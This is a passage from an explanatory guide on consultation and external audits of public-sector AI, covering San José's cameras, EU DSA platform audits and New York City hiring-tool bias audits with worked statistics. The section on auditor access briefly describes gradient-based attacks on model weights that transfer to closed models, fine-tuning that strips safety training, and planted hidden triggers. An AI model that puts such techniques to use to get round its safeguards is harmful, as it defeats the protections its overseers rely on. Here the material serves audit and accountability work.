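The institute chose the NHS AI Lab to run the workshops because many applicants lacked the staff to do so and might play down criticism. It also says the organiser should be independent of the NHS, which is hard to reconcile with choosing an NHS laboratory.

The workshops count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Two of the committee's eleven members would come from patient communities, which counts as placation because the other nine could outvote them. But the committee can refuse access to the data, so the panel at least speaks to people who can stop a project. This was a design for a trial, and the institute itself said that such assessments were not ready for general use.

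### San José's cameras

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told its staff to find out whether object detection (software that recognises things in images) could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking rule. *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (Hammon, 2024) reports that in December city employees began driving through one council district with a camera on a municipal vehicle. Technology companies used the footage to train their algorithms to detect things such as potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles with people living in them.

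Homeless residents had good reason to worry about the last two. San José had about 6,300 homeless people, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government, and about 70% of them lived outdoors or in vehicles. The council had also agreed to develop policies that would ban recreational vehicles near schools and add tow-away zones.

The city's digital privacy office expected objections. It was already working with AIMLab, a group at Data & Society, on an impact assessment that let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. According to the lab's account in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), the lab heard mostly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represented homeless people.

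Many participants feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles rather than help them find housing, and they wanted to know its purpose. They also talked about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and a lack of support for people with mental health problems, and asked whether the city was doing enough to stop people losing their homes.

In 2024, before the assessment was finished, The Guardian ran a front-page story on the pilot. The public reaction was fierce, and one advocacy group called the project dystopian. The city then shifted the pilot's goals from lived-in vehicles and encampments towards road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

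The city kept object detection, and the assessment gave residents no right to stop it if officials changed their minds again. A new list of targets also could not affect rents or the number of shelter places.

Young and Kneese think the article did more than the assessment to make the city act, although both raised many of the same concerns. Their judgement is credible, partly because Data & Society had an interest in crediting its own assessment instead. Nobody can know what the city would have done without the article. But the assessment probably affected what the city did next, because it had already shown officials a use of the cameras that residents wanted.

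City staff told the lab that an assessment held in public, or published earlier, could have answered some of the article's concerns. Young and Kneese now recommend open hearings and early publication of findings, with separate sessions for the people most at risk. They also want assessors to report directly to senior officials and to build links with journalists, though a city may be less willing to let assessors in if it expects them to brief the press.

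### The Spanish proposals for EU assessments

The San José assessment depended on the city wanting one. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires an assessment but does not require consultation. Russo Botero and Scott fear that deployers will treat the assessment as a form to fill in on their own. They wrote their proposals for CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, with a coalition of 17 organisations.

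Under this proposal, affected groups, specialists in the field and experts on fundamental rights would discuss the particular setting rather than only answer a closed questionnaire. The deployer would have to address their concerns and justify its decisions to them. It would also have to be prepared to halt or refuse deployment if the system crosses a red line or if the deployer cannot show that an interference with rights is proportionate. Authorities would review assessments before harm occurs, people could challenge the results, and public participation would have its own funding.

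The option to refuse a system is the most valuable part, because without it participants can only adjust one that will be deployed anyway. But the proposals do not move participants far up Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because the deployer would still decide, though it would have to give reasons that others could contest.

### Whether participation changes systems

Researchers have done much more to describe how organisations involve people than to measure the results. Mushkani's catalogue records who took part and when, but a project's inclusion doesn't show how much participation changed it. Only six of the 131 projects are public consultations. This count probably understates how common consultation is, because Mushkani excluded projects in which participants had no documented way to influence decisions. The searches also relied mainly on English and German sources.

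Individual projects report benefits from consultation. *The Right to AI* credits a healthcare project with reducing diagnostic bias after patients and clinicians helped design it, and *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites research in which front-line users improved performance and found risks that developers might have missed. Measuring how much the participants contributed would require a comparison with similar projects that left them out. People are also more likely to write up a consultation that went well.

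Whether the system changed may be the wrong measure of success. One researcher told Kim and colleagues about a non-profit that benefited from a joint project but chose not to use the resulting algorithm day to day. That outcome was a success if the non-profit had good reasons for its choice.

Stronger evidence comes from environmental policy. Gilman cites a 2008 US National Academies review, which found that public participation was associated with better and more legitimate decisions on average. Participation may not be the cause, because agencies that consult well may also be better run. It is still reasonable to expect some benefit from a well-designed consultation on AI, though that benefit isn't guaranteed.

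### Objections to consultation

The most serious objection to consultation is that it is often token. *Going public* (2023) found that participation at commercial AI laboratories gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) argues, in effect, that some participation is better than none. That is true if the organisation can still change its plans. If a city has already signed the contract and fixed every detail, an honest notice would be better than a hearing, because a hearing takes up people's evenings and gives the city false evidence of support. Gilman warns that token consultation breeds distrust, which would make the next consultation harder.

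Critics also say, usually correctly, that the people who turn up don't represent everyone else. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of the AI practitioners interviewed said that their samples were not inclusive enough. How much this matters depends on what the city wants to learn. If one carer points out that the assistant ignores her benefit, she has found a real problem whether or not she is typical. But the city can't learn from twelve carers how many others share their opinion of the advice desk. For that, it needs to survey a random sample. The Ada Lovelace Institute applies the same distinction to its panel, seeking a range of experience without claiming that the panel is statistically representative.

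Repeated consultation tires people. Some representatives in Providence were attending three to five meetings a week. Arnstein also quotes a woman who complained that nothing ever came of the surveys, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. Paying participants deals with part of her complaint. To deal with the rest, the city should look at what claimants have already told other departments, ask only about decisions that are still open, and report back.

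Gilman argues that people don't need to know how to build an algorithm to have an opinion on how it should affect their lives, though some officials doubt that ordinary people can judge complex technology. In 2019 the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn learned that their landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. They objected that the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour, and that the landlord might use the data to evict them. After they protested and filed a legal complaint, he dropped the plan. Some questions do need specialists, such as whether a developer can halve an error rate in six months, but tenants can judge whether they should have to show their faces to a camera to get home.

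### Signs of a real process

The clearest sign is a published record of what participants asked for, what the organisation did about it and why. Mushkani suggests that any record of participation should state the stage at which it happened, which groups took part, which decisions they influenced, and how their input reached those decisions. For the benefits assistant, part of the record might look like this:

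| What claimants asked for | What the city did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant should never tell people they are unlikely to qualify | Accepted before launch | People it wrongly discourages may never apply |
| Keep the walk-in desk | Accepted for two years | Some claimants cannot use the website |
| Hire two advisers and drop the assistant | Rejected by the council | With the first change, the council expects the assistant to bring in more claims |

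A sceptical reader can also check whether the dates show that the city consulted before it signed the contract, whether the budget includes pay, interpreters and money for changes, and whether participants approved the summary of what they said. Participants should also have a way to challenge the city's answers, since, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, publishing an assessment does not amount to accountability.

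Rejected requests are not in themselves a bad sign. If the city accepted every request, it may have asked only about things it was already willing to change.

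## How to set up an external audit

During its consultation, the city promised claimants that the benefits assistant would never tell anyone they were unlikely to qualify. A claimant can't check this because she sees only her own conversations, and the city has an interest in reporting that it has kept the promise. An external auditor could check, but how useful the auditor's report is depends largely on decisions the city makes before the audit starts.

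### Commissioned, mandatory and uninvited audits

An organisation that commissions an audit voluntarily usually controls what the auditor looks at. The hiring-software company pymetrics hired academic researchers to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and they published their method and results in full. But several pymetrics employees were co-authors of the paper, and Raji and colleagues point out that the company helped to frame the questions. When pymetrics advertised the work as a "third-party audit", other researchers protested in an open letter. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classes it as a second-party audit because the researchers were contractors.

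Laws that require an audit often let the company choose the auditor, as EU law does for large online platforms and New York City law does for hiring software.

Uninvited investigations have produced many of the best-known findings. The news organisation ProPublica showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition products for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups. After Gender Shades, an outside audit, exposed the gap, NIST made the comparison and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

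Uninvited investigators choose their own questions and publish what they like, but the company can ignore them or borrow their methods for its own claims. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups using a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used. The claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

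No law requires an audit of the benefits assistant, so the city would have to commission one and write into the contract the protections a good law would provide.

### What to audit, and against which criteria

The city could ask for an audit of the underlying model, the assistant that residents use, or the department that runs it. A model audit would show little about local benefit rules. An assistant audit would cover the supplier's instructions, the filters and the rulebook the assistant uses. A department audit would cover who reads complaints, who approves updates and whether anyone retests the assistant after an update. The city should start with the assistant, because the promise to claimants is about the assistant, and add the department's handling of updates, because one update could break that promise.

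Broad audits tend to produce vague results. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on "auditing Facebook" because its harms were too diffuse to fit any template. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing a question like "Is there bias?" with a specific one, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of US fair housing law.

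Complaints can help the city choose its questions. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how well the homes did at their next inspection. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and a discouraged claimant may not know she has anything to complain about. The auditor should therefore also test subjects that no one has complained about to the city.

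Criteria can come from the law, a published standard or the organisation's own promises, which are easy to meet if it promised little. The city also can't order "an audit" and expect a standard product. Costanza-Chock and co-authors catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Only 7% of the practitioners who answered said that they used a standardised framework and set of tools. The survey's percentages are rough, because only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit and most of the 152 were in the United States, but the 7% figure is low enough to be convincing.

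### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from other industries, including those for company accounts, organic food, children's products and nursing homes. Ten are third-party schemes. In six of those, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and in the other four a regulator does. All six company-paid schemes require auditors to be accredited, and two also require them to rotate between clients.

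There is fairly strong evidence that auditors are less reliable when the company they audit pays them. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they were inspecting. Car owners choose lenient emissions testers when they can, and testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Selling other services to the same client makes the conflict of interest worse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

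Auditors can also become too familiar with a client. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Requiring clients to change auditors regularly may help, but the evidence is mixed, since a new auditor has to spend time learning how the client works.

The city could prevent both the supplier and its own project team from choosing the auditor. For example, the council's audit committee could pick the auditor, hold the fee and bar the auditor from selling anything else to the city or the supplier for two years. This would still be a second-party audit of the assistant, because the auditor would be working for the city, but nobody whose work is being audited would control the next contract.

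Auditors need skill as well as independence. Food safety inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed on how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and training and peer review made them more consistent in a randomised trial. The city's auditor needs people who know benefit law and speak the supported languages, as well as someone who can test software.

Raji and colleagues favour having a professional body accredit AI auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends that regulators consider accreditation, although the people surveyed for it ranked this among their lowest priorities for regulation. Until a trusted scheme exists, the city should ask candidates for their past reports, though it may not get many. When the survey's researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results.

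### What each kind of access reveals

Each kind of access beyond black-box querying shows something that querying cannot, or cannot show reliably.

| Access | What the city's auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether two invented claimants who differ in one trait get different advice |
| Code and instructions | Whether anything in the software enforces the city's promise, or the model merely tends to keep it |
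| Training and test data | Whether the developer trained the system on the questions used to test it |
| Logs of real conversations | What residents actually ask, and how often they get a wrong answer |
| Staff interviews | What happens to a complaint, and which known faults the team decided to live with |
| Model internals | Rare failures that ordinary questions would not trigger |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone can't support a demanding audit. An auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger planted in training. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a response. If the assistant refuses to discuss another claimant, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that the supplier could later remove. A developer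 who knows what the test contains can also adjust the system's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access allows stronger attacks. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes in an input would alter the output, and use them to search systematically for failures. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to type one. Attackers can sometimes use this method without the target's weights. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models from 2023, began as white-box attacks on openly available models.

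A model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Test conversations that show no flattery would be weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently in the next one. Casper and colleagues accept that such techniques are imperfect, and the information may be there in a form the classifier can't detect.

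An auditor who can fine-tune the model can look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo safety training almost completely.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model, such as the code, the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Researchers who could examine widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material that others had overlooked, including material related to child abuse. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can also test something else.

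The case for deeper access is persuasive about what auditors could do with it. It rests on a review of techniques rather than a comparison of audits of the same system at different levels of access, so it doesn't show how many more faults a typical auditor would find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show the system's actual behavior. They can also expose false explanations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers set up TikTok accounts that never left a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that they had commented on similar videos.

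The two positions are compatible, because a minimum can be necessary without being enough. A city's auditor would probably learn more about the benefits assistant from the conversation logs and the supplier's instructions than from the weights, which the frontier developer is unlikely to share anyway. Access to the model's internals would be much more useful to someone auditing the underlying model.

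### Protecting secrets

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which could help criminals as well as competitors. These worries are reasonable, but other industries have managed similar ones. Every scheme that Raji and colleagues studied gives auditors some access to confidential information.

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards. A developer can let auditors run tests on a model through a remote interface without being able to copy the weights. In one version, auditors build their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Auditors who need full access can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Auditors can face legal penalties if they break confidentiality or use what they learn for personal gain. Casper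 and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

The technical safeguards are the least settled. Some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct part of the model, so someone has to resolve disputes over which requests are safe. The city's own confidential data poses a simpler problem but is no less sensitive, since the logs contain claimants' accounts of illness, debt and violence at home. The auditor could read a sample on the city's computers after staff have removed names and addresses. The confidentiality clause should cover this personal data and any security weakness the city hasn't yet repaired, but not the findings.

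The city should also avoid giving the supplier too much warning of an audit. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. A supplier can likewise make temporary improvements for an audit, so the auditor should submit some questions through ordinary public accounts on dates that nobody else knows.

### How sure the auditor should be

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the organisation met the criteria, which takes considerably more evidence. The levels proposed for frontier developers are more elaborate.

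For a numerical criterion, the auditor can calculate how much evidence is enough. Take the city's promise of correct advice in at least 95% of cases. The auditor grades 400 randomly chosen questions from residents, and the assistant gets 384 right, or 96%. The standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 400) = 0.0098, or about one percentage point

The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.645 standard errors below the result, at about 94.4%. The assistant met the standard on the sample, but the auditor can't yet say with 95% confidence that it meets the standard overall. She would need about 1,040 questions with the same 96% score to raise the limit to 95%. The city's promise covers every language the assistant supports, so with five languages she would have to grade about 5,200 answers. If the city can't afford that, it should accept a weaker conclusion and say so publicly.

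### Who sees the report, and who acts on it

Auditors often lack the power to make clients act on their recommendations. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the client never made. The next table lists other things auditors said they needed but lacked.

| Unmet need | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
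| Power to require changes before launch | 53% |
| Reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Freedom to publish a report | 37% |

No first-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked it. Only 12 respondents were first-party auditors and 11 were third-party, so a few different answers would have changed these figures a lot, but the pattern is expected.

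Publishing audit results puts pressure on the client and lets other people check the auditor, but it costs money and can distort what inspectors do. US restaurant grades became inflated, and one grading scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. The American body that oversees financial auditors compromises by not publishing certain defects in an audit firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Raji and colleagues recommend similar partial disclosure for AI, with a register of all audits, public summaries, and fuller reports for regulators.

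The city could give the council the full report and, on the same day, publish a summary that leaves out unrepaired security holes. Its contract with the supplier should set a deadline for repairs and reserve money for them. After the repairs, the auditor should test again. Repeated audits of Facebook showed that it still delivered job and housing advertisements in discriminatory ways after saying it would stop.

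### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies several of these choices on a large scale. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those that about 10% or more of the EU's population visit each month, to have an independent audit at least once a year.

The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) require the platform to open its data, computer systems, test environments and premises to auditors and make its staff available to them. The platform may not influence the auditors' methods. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. They rate the platform's compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

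The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and has a large influence on the audit criteria. The auditor writes the criteria but must base them on the benchmarks that the platform uses to check its own compliance. An auditor who finds a benchmark too weak can comment on it, but if the platform meets the benchmark, the conclusion is still a form of "positive". According to the *Internet Regulation Updater* from Deloitte, one of the main DSA auditors, numerous audit providers and platforms had recommended basing the criteria on company benchmarks.

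Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors in the first round, published in late 2024, checked the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The accounting firm EY reached positive conclusions on this duty at Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. At Facebook and Instagram, it took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had stated, so a child who typed a false birth year would not count as a minor. At YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures.

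TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more open about a different duty, to let users change how the platform recommends videos. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether those controls had worked throughout the year, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues note that the other platforms were about as hard to verify. If auditors who admit what they couldn't check give worse marks than those who don't, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who are less open.

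This study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. The researchers also work on the method they recommend instead, which tests platforms with automated sock puppets. The regulation already mentions such tests, but auditors have to test an algorithm itself only where they have reasonable doubts or think it necessary, so a trusting auditor can do much less than a sceptical one. *DSA Audits*, from the DSA Observatory, a research project that follows the law, found a similar pattern in influencer advertising. Auditors at eight platforms interpreted the duty differently and found all eight compliant.

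In the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, EY audited five of the eight social media platforms, while KPMG, Deloitte and FTI Consulting audited one each, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the big firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

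These auditors do report failures. In the second round, KPMG (2026) counted negative overall opinions for 19 of 21 platforms. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, 79% were positive and only 6% negative, down from 11% negative the year before. A single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 40 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would get at least one 92% of the time (1 − 0.94^40). A reader interested in a particular obligation will therefore learn more from the conclusion on it than from the overall opinion.

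It is harder to tell whether payment has made auditors lenient. FTI's first audit of X was relatively critical, even on matters the European Commission was investigating, and X then changed auditors. Of 19 services with two rounds of published reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have dropped FTI for its criticism, as the research on car inspections would predict, but the timing doesn't prove it.

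The third round, which was still coming out at the start of December 2026, includes a contrary case. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. So an auditor paid by the company can be firm, but two failing marks did not change the company's policy. That requires a regulator such as the European Commission, which can impose fines.

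The criteria improved in one way in the same round. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, so auditors can refer to a benchmark other than the company's own. Scott and Jahangir still warn that the documents don't address whether the platforms keep users safe.

The audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts four months after notification, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first report would be due around December 2027.

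### Legal protection for outside researchers

Auditors who investigate a company without its permission face legal risks that hired auditors mostly avoid. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying ads on its platform, and later disabled their accounts. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

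In the United States, much of the fear comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that companies have used against people who collect data automatically in breach of a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act. But a journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts were divided and that the legal threat remained.

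A common proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from hacking charges if they act in good faith. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is otherwise sceptical of audits, supports one. A narrow definition of "researcher" could leave out journalists and campaign groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital to any system of AI oversight. Raji and colleagues would also give a wide range of auditors access, and withdraw the credentials of any who sold a company's information or neglected privacy.

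Without waiting for legislation, the city could publish a promise not to take action against anyone who tests the assistant with invented claimants, leaves real people's data alone and gives the city 60 days to fix a security hole before disclosing it publicly. The supplier would have to make the same promise, or its terms of use could still expose testers to a lawsuit.

### Whether audits entrench the companies they examine

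In 2023 the AI Now Institute objected to the growing reliance on audits in technology policy. Audits, impact assessments and rules on data access all require companies to follow a procedure, which large companies can absorb as a business expense. Nobody has agreed on which harms count, so a company or its auditor can focus on those that threaten the company least. Technology companies have built their own audit tools, and consultancies sell audits as a service. AI Now argues that audits draw attention and effort away from stricter remedies, such as outright bans on some practices. It thinks inviting affected communities to take part doesn't solve this, because it gives more unpaid work to the people with the fewest resources.

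The DSA audits support part of this objection, since platforms supply the benchmarks and a handful of accounting firms do most of the checking. AI Now is less critical of other kinds of audit. It credits audits that companies did not invite, including Gender Shades and ProPublica's, with a pivotal part in public campaigns, and sees value in narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithm behind the travel site Trivago. Its case is therefore strongest against broad audits that the audited company pays for.

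Raji and colleagues share much of the diagnosis but want to fix audits by having a public board oversee auditors, who would be paid from a central fund and guaranteed access. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues, more practically, that algorithmic auditing will persist but its form isn't settled, so critics can do more good by shaping it than by standing aside. This is sensible advice, though it doesn't address the worry that audits crowd out stronger rules.

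There is little evidence either way on whether lawmakers have settled for audits when they could have passed bans, and this is very hard to establish from outside. A legislature can do both, as the EU did when its AI Act banned some uses of AI and required assessments for others.

The city could face a small version of the same problem. If residents object to the closure of the walk-in advice desk and an official replies that the assistant passed its audit, the official is using the audit to defend a decision that the auditor never examined. The council can make that harder by listing the questions the auditor was not asked on the report's first page.

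## Worked example: a bias audit of a hiring tool in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a narrow audit requirement for employers that use software to screen job applicants. An auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races, and the employer publishes the figures. The law specifies the calculations, so readers can check them using the published table.

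### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give a candidate a score, classification or recommendation, if the result will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It covers hiring and promotion, including early screening as well as the final choice.

Whether a hiring tool needs an audit depends largely on the word "substantially". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives it three meanings: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Suppose two employers rent the same résumé scorer and combine its score with a skills test and a manager's opinion. The first gives the score 40% of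 the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, while the second weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant has no way to tell which employer is which.

The law also does not cover the search for candidates. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer can use a tool to search a résumé bank or invite applications without an audit, because these potential candidates have not yet applied for a specific job.

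### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. A tool that only gives scores has no selection rate, so the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 600 people apply, 400 from one group and 200 from another. If 220 people in the first group (55%) and 80 in the second (40%) score above the median, the second group's impact ratio is 40/55, or 0.73.

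The employer may use a cutoff far from the median. If it interviews only the top 60 scorers, and 54 come from the first group and six from the second, the selection rates are 13.5% and 3%. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.22, but the published figure is still 0.73.

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for each combination, such as Asian women, which gives 23 ratios for one tool. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the software vendor, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rule leaves many choices to the auditor, including how to access the tool and interpret the evidence.

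Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each category, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Candidates can ask for another way to apply, though the employer does not have to offer one. The employer needs a new audit every year. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

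The law sets no pass mark. In one of the sample audits in the department's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law.

Readers usually compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

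### An invented audit

Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose applicants for interview, and 620 people apply.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 | |
| B | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.95 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.62 |

Group B's ratio is below 0.8, but a different batch of applicants would have given a somewhat different figure. The last column, which the city doesn't require, shows the range of long-run ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

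The usual method works on the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise well above one. If the tool selects x of the n applicants in each group, the standard error of the logarithm is

SE = √(1/x_B − 1/n_B + 1/x_A − 1/n_A)

and the interval runs from ratio × e^(−1.96 × SE) to ratio × e^(1.96 × SE). For group B:

- SE = √(1/42 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400) = √0.0246 = 0.157
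- 1.96 × 0.157 = 0.308
- lower limit: 0.70 × e^(−0.308) = 0.51
- upper limit: 0.70 × e^(0.308) = 0.95

The whole interval is below 1, so there is fairly good evidence that the tool selects group B less often than group A. But the interval includes 0.8, so the true ratio could be above or below the four-fifths benchmark. If the selection rates stayed the same, the employer would need about 5.3 times as many applicants, or roughly 3,200 across the two groups, to bring the upper limit down to 0.8.

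Group C's ratio is slightly worse than group B's and tells the reader almost nothing. The tool might select its members a quarter as often as group A's, or half as often again. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.83. Even a tool that treated everybody alike, and selected 30% of every group in the long run, would select four or fewer of 20 people about 24% of the time, which is enough to put their ratio below 0.8. (The interval formula is also only approximate for numbers this small.)

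The department's own specimen audit of a selection tool has the same problem. Its only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, and is based on seven selections from 17 applicants. An eighth selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives that category's numbers and explains the omission. This avoids some false alarms, but a tool could disadvantage a small group for years without any audit reporting that group's ratio. Pooling several years of data would be better where the tool hasn't changed.

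### What published audits report

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

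An earlier collection of 13 reports looks much better, with 96% of its 386 ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because those reports average about 30 ratios each, and if each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, 71% of reports would contain at least one low ratio. It is therefore more useful to ask which groups have low ratios and how many people are in them than to ask whether an audit has any low ratios.

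The larger collection also shows that the tables can be unreliable. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors infer it. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If 50 more people had applied in the invented audit without stating their race, and all were in group B, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 42/250 (the tool rejected all 50) to 92/250 (it selected all 50). Its ratio could then be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the necessary figures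 could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and a milder one that spread the unknown applicants across the groups lowered the figure to 28%.

Employers can also rely on data pooled from other users of the same tool, even users hiring for different jobs. Suppose other employers contribute 4,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B, and the tool selects 30% of each group. Once the auditor adds the invented employer's 600 applicants from these groups, group B's overall ratio is 0.97, and the audit no longer shows the employer's own ratio of 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

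If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. At least one auditor gave made-up applicants randomly generated scores, which show nothing about how the tool treats real applicants.

### What the audit leaves out

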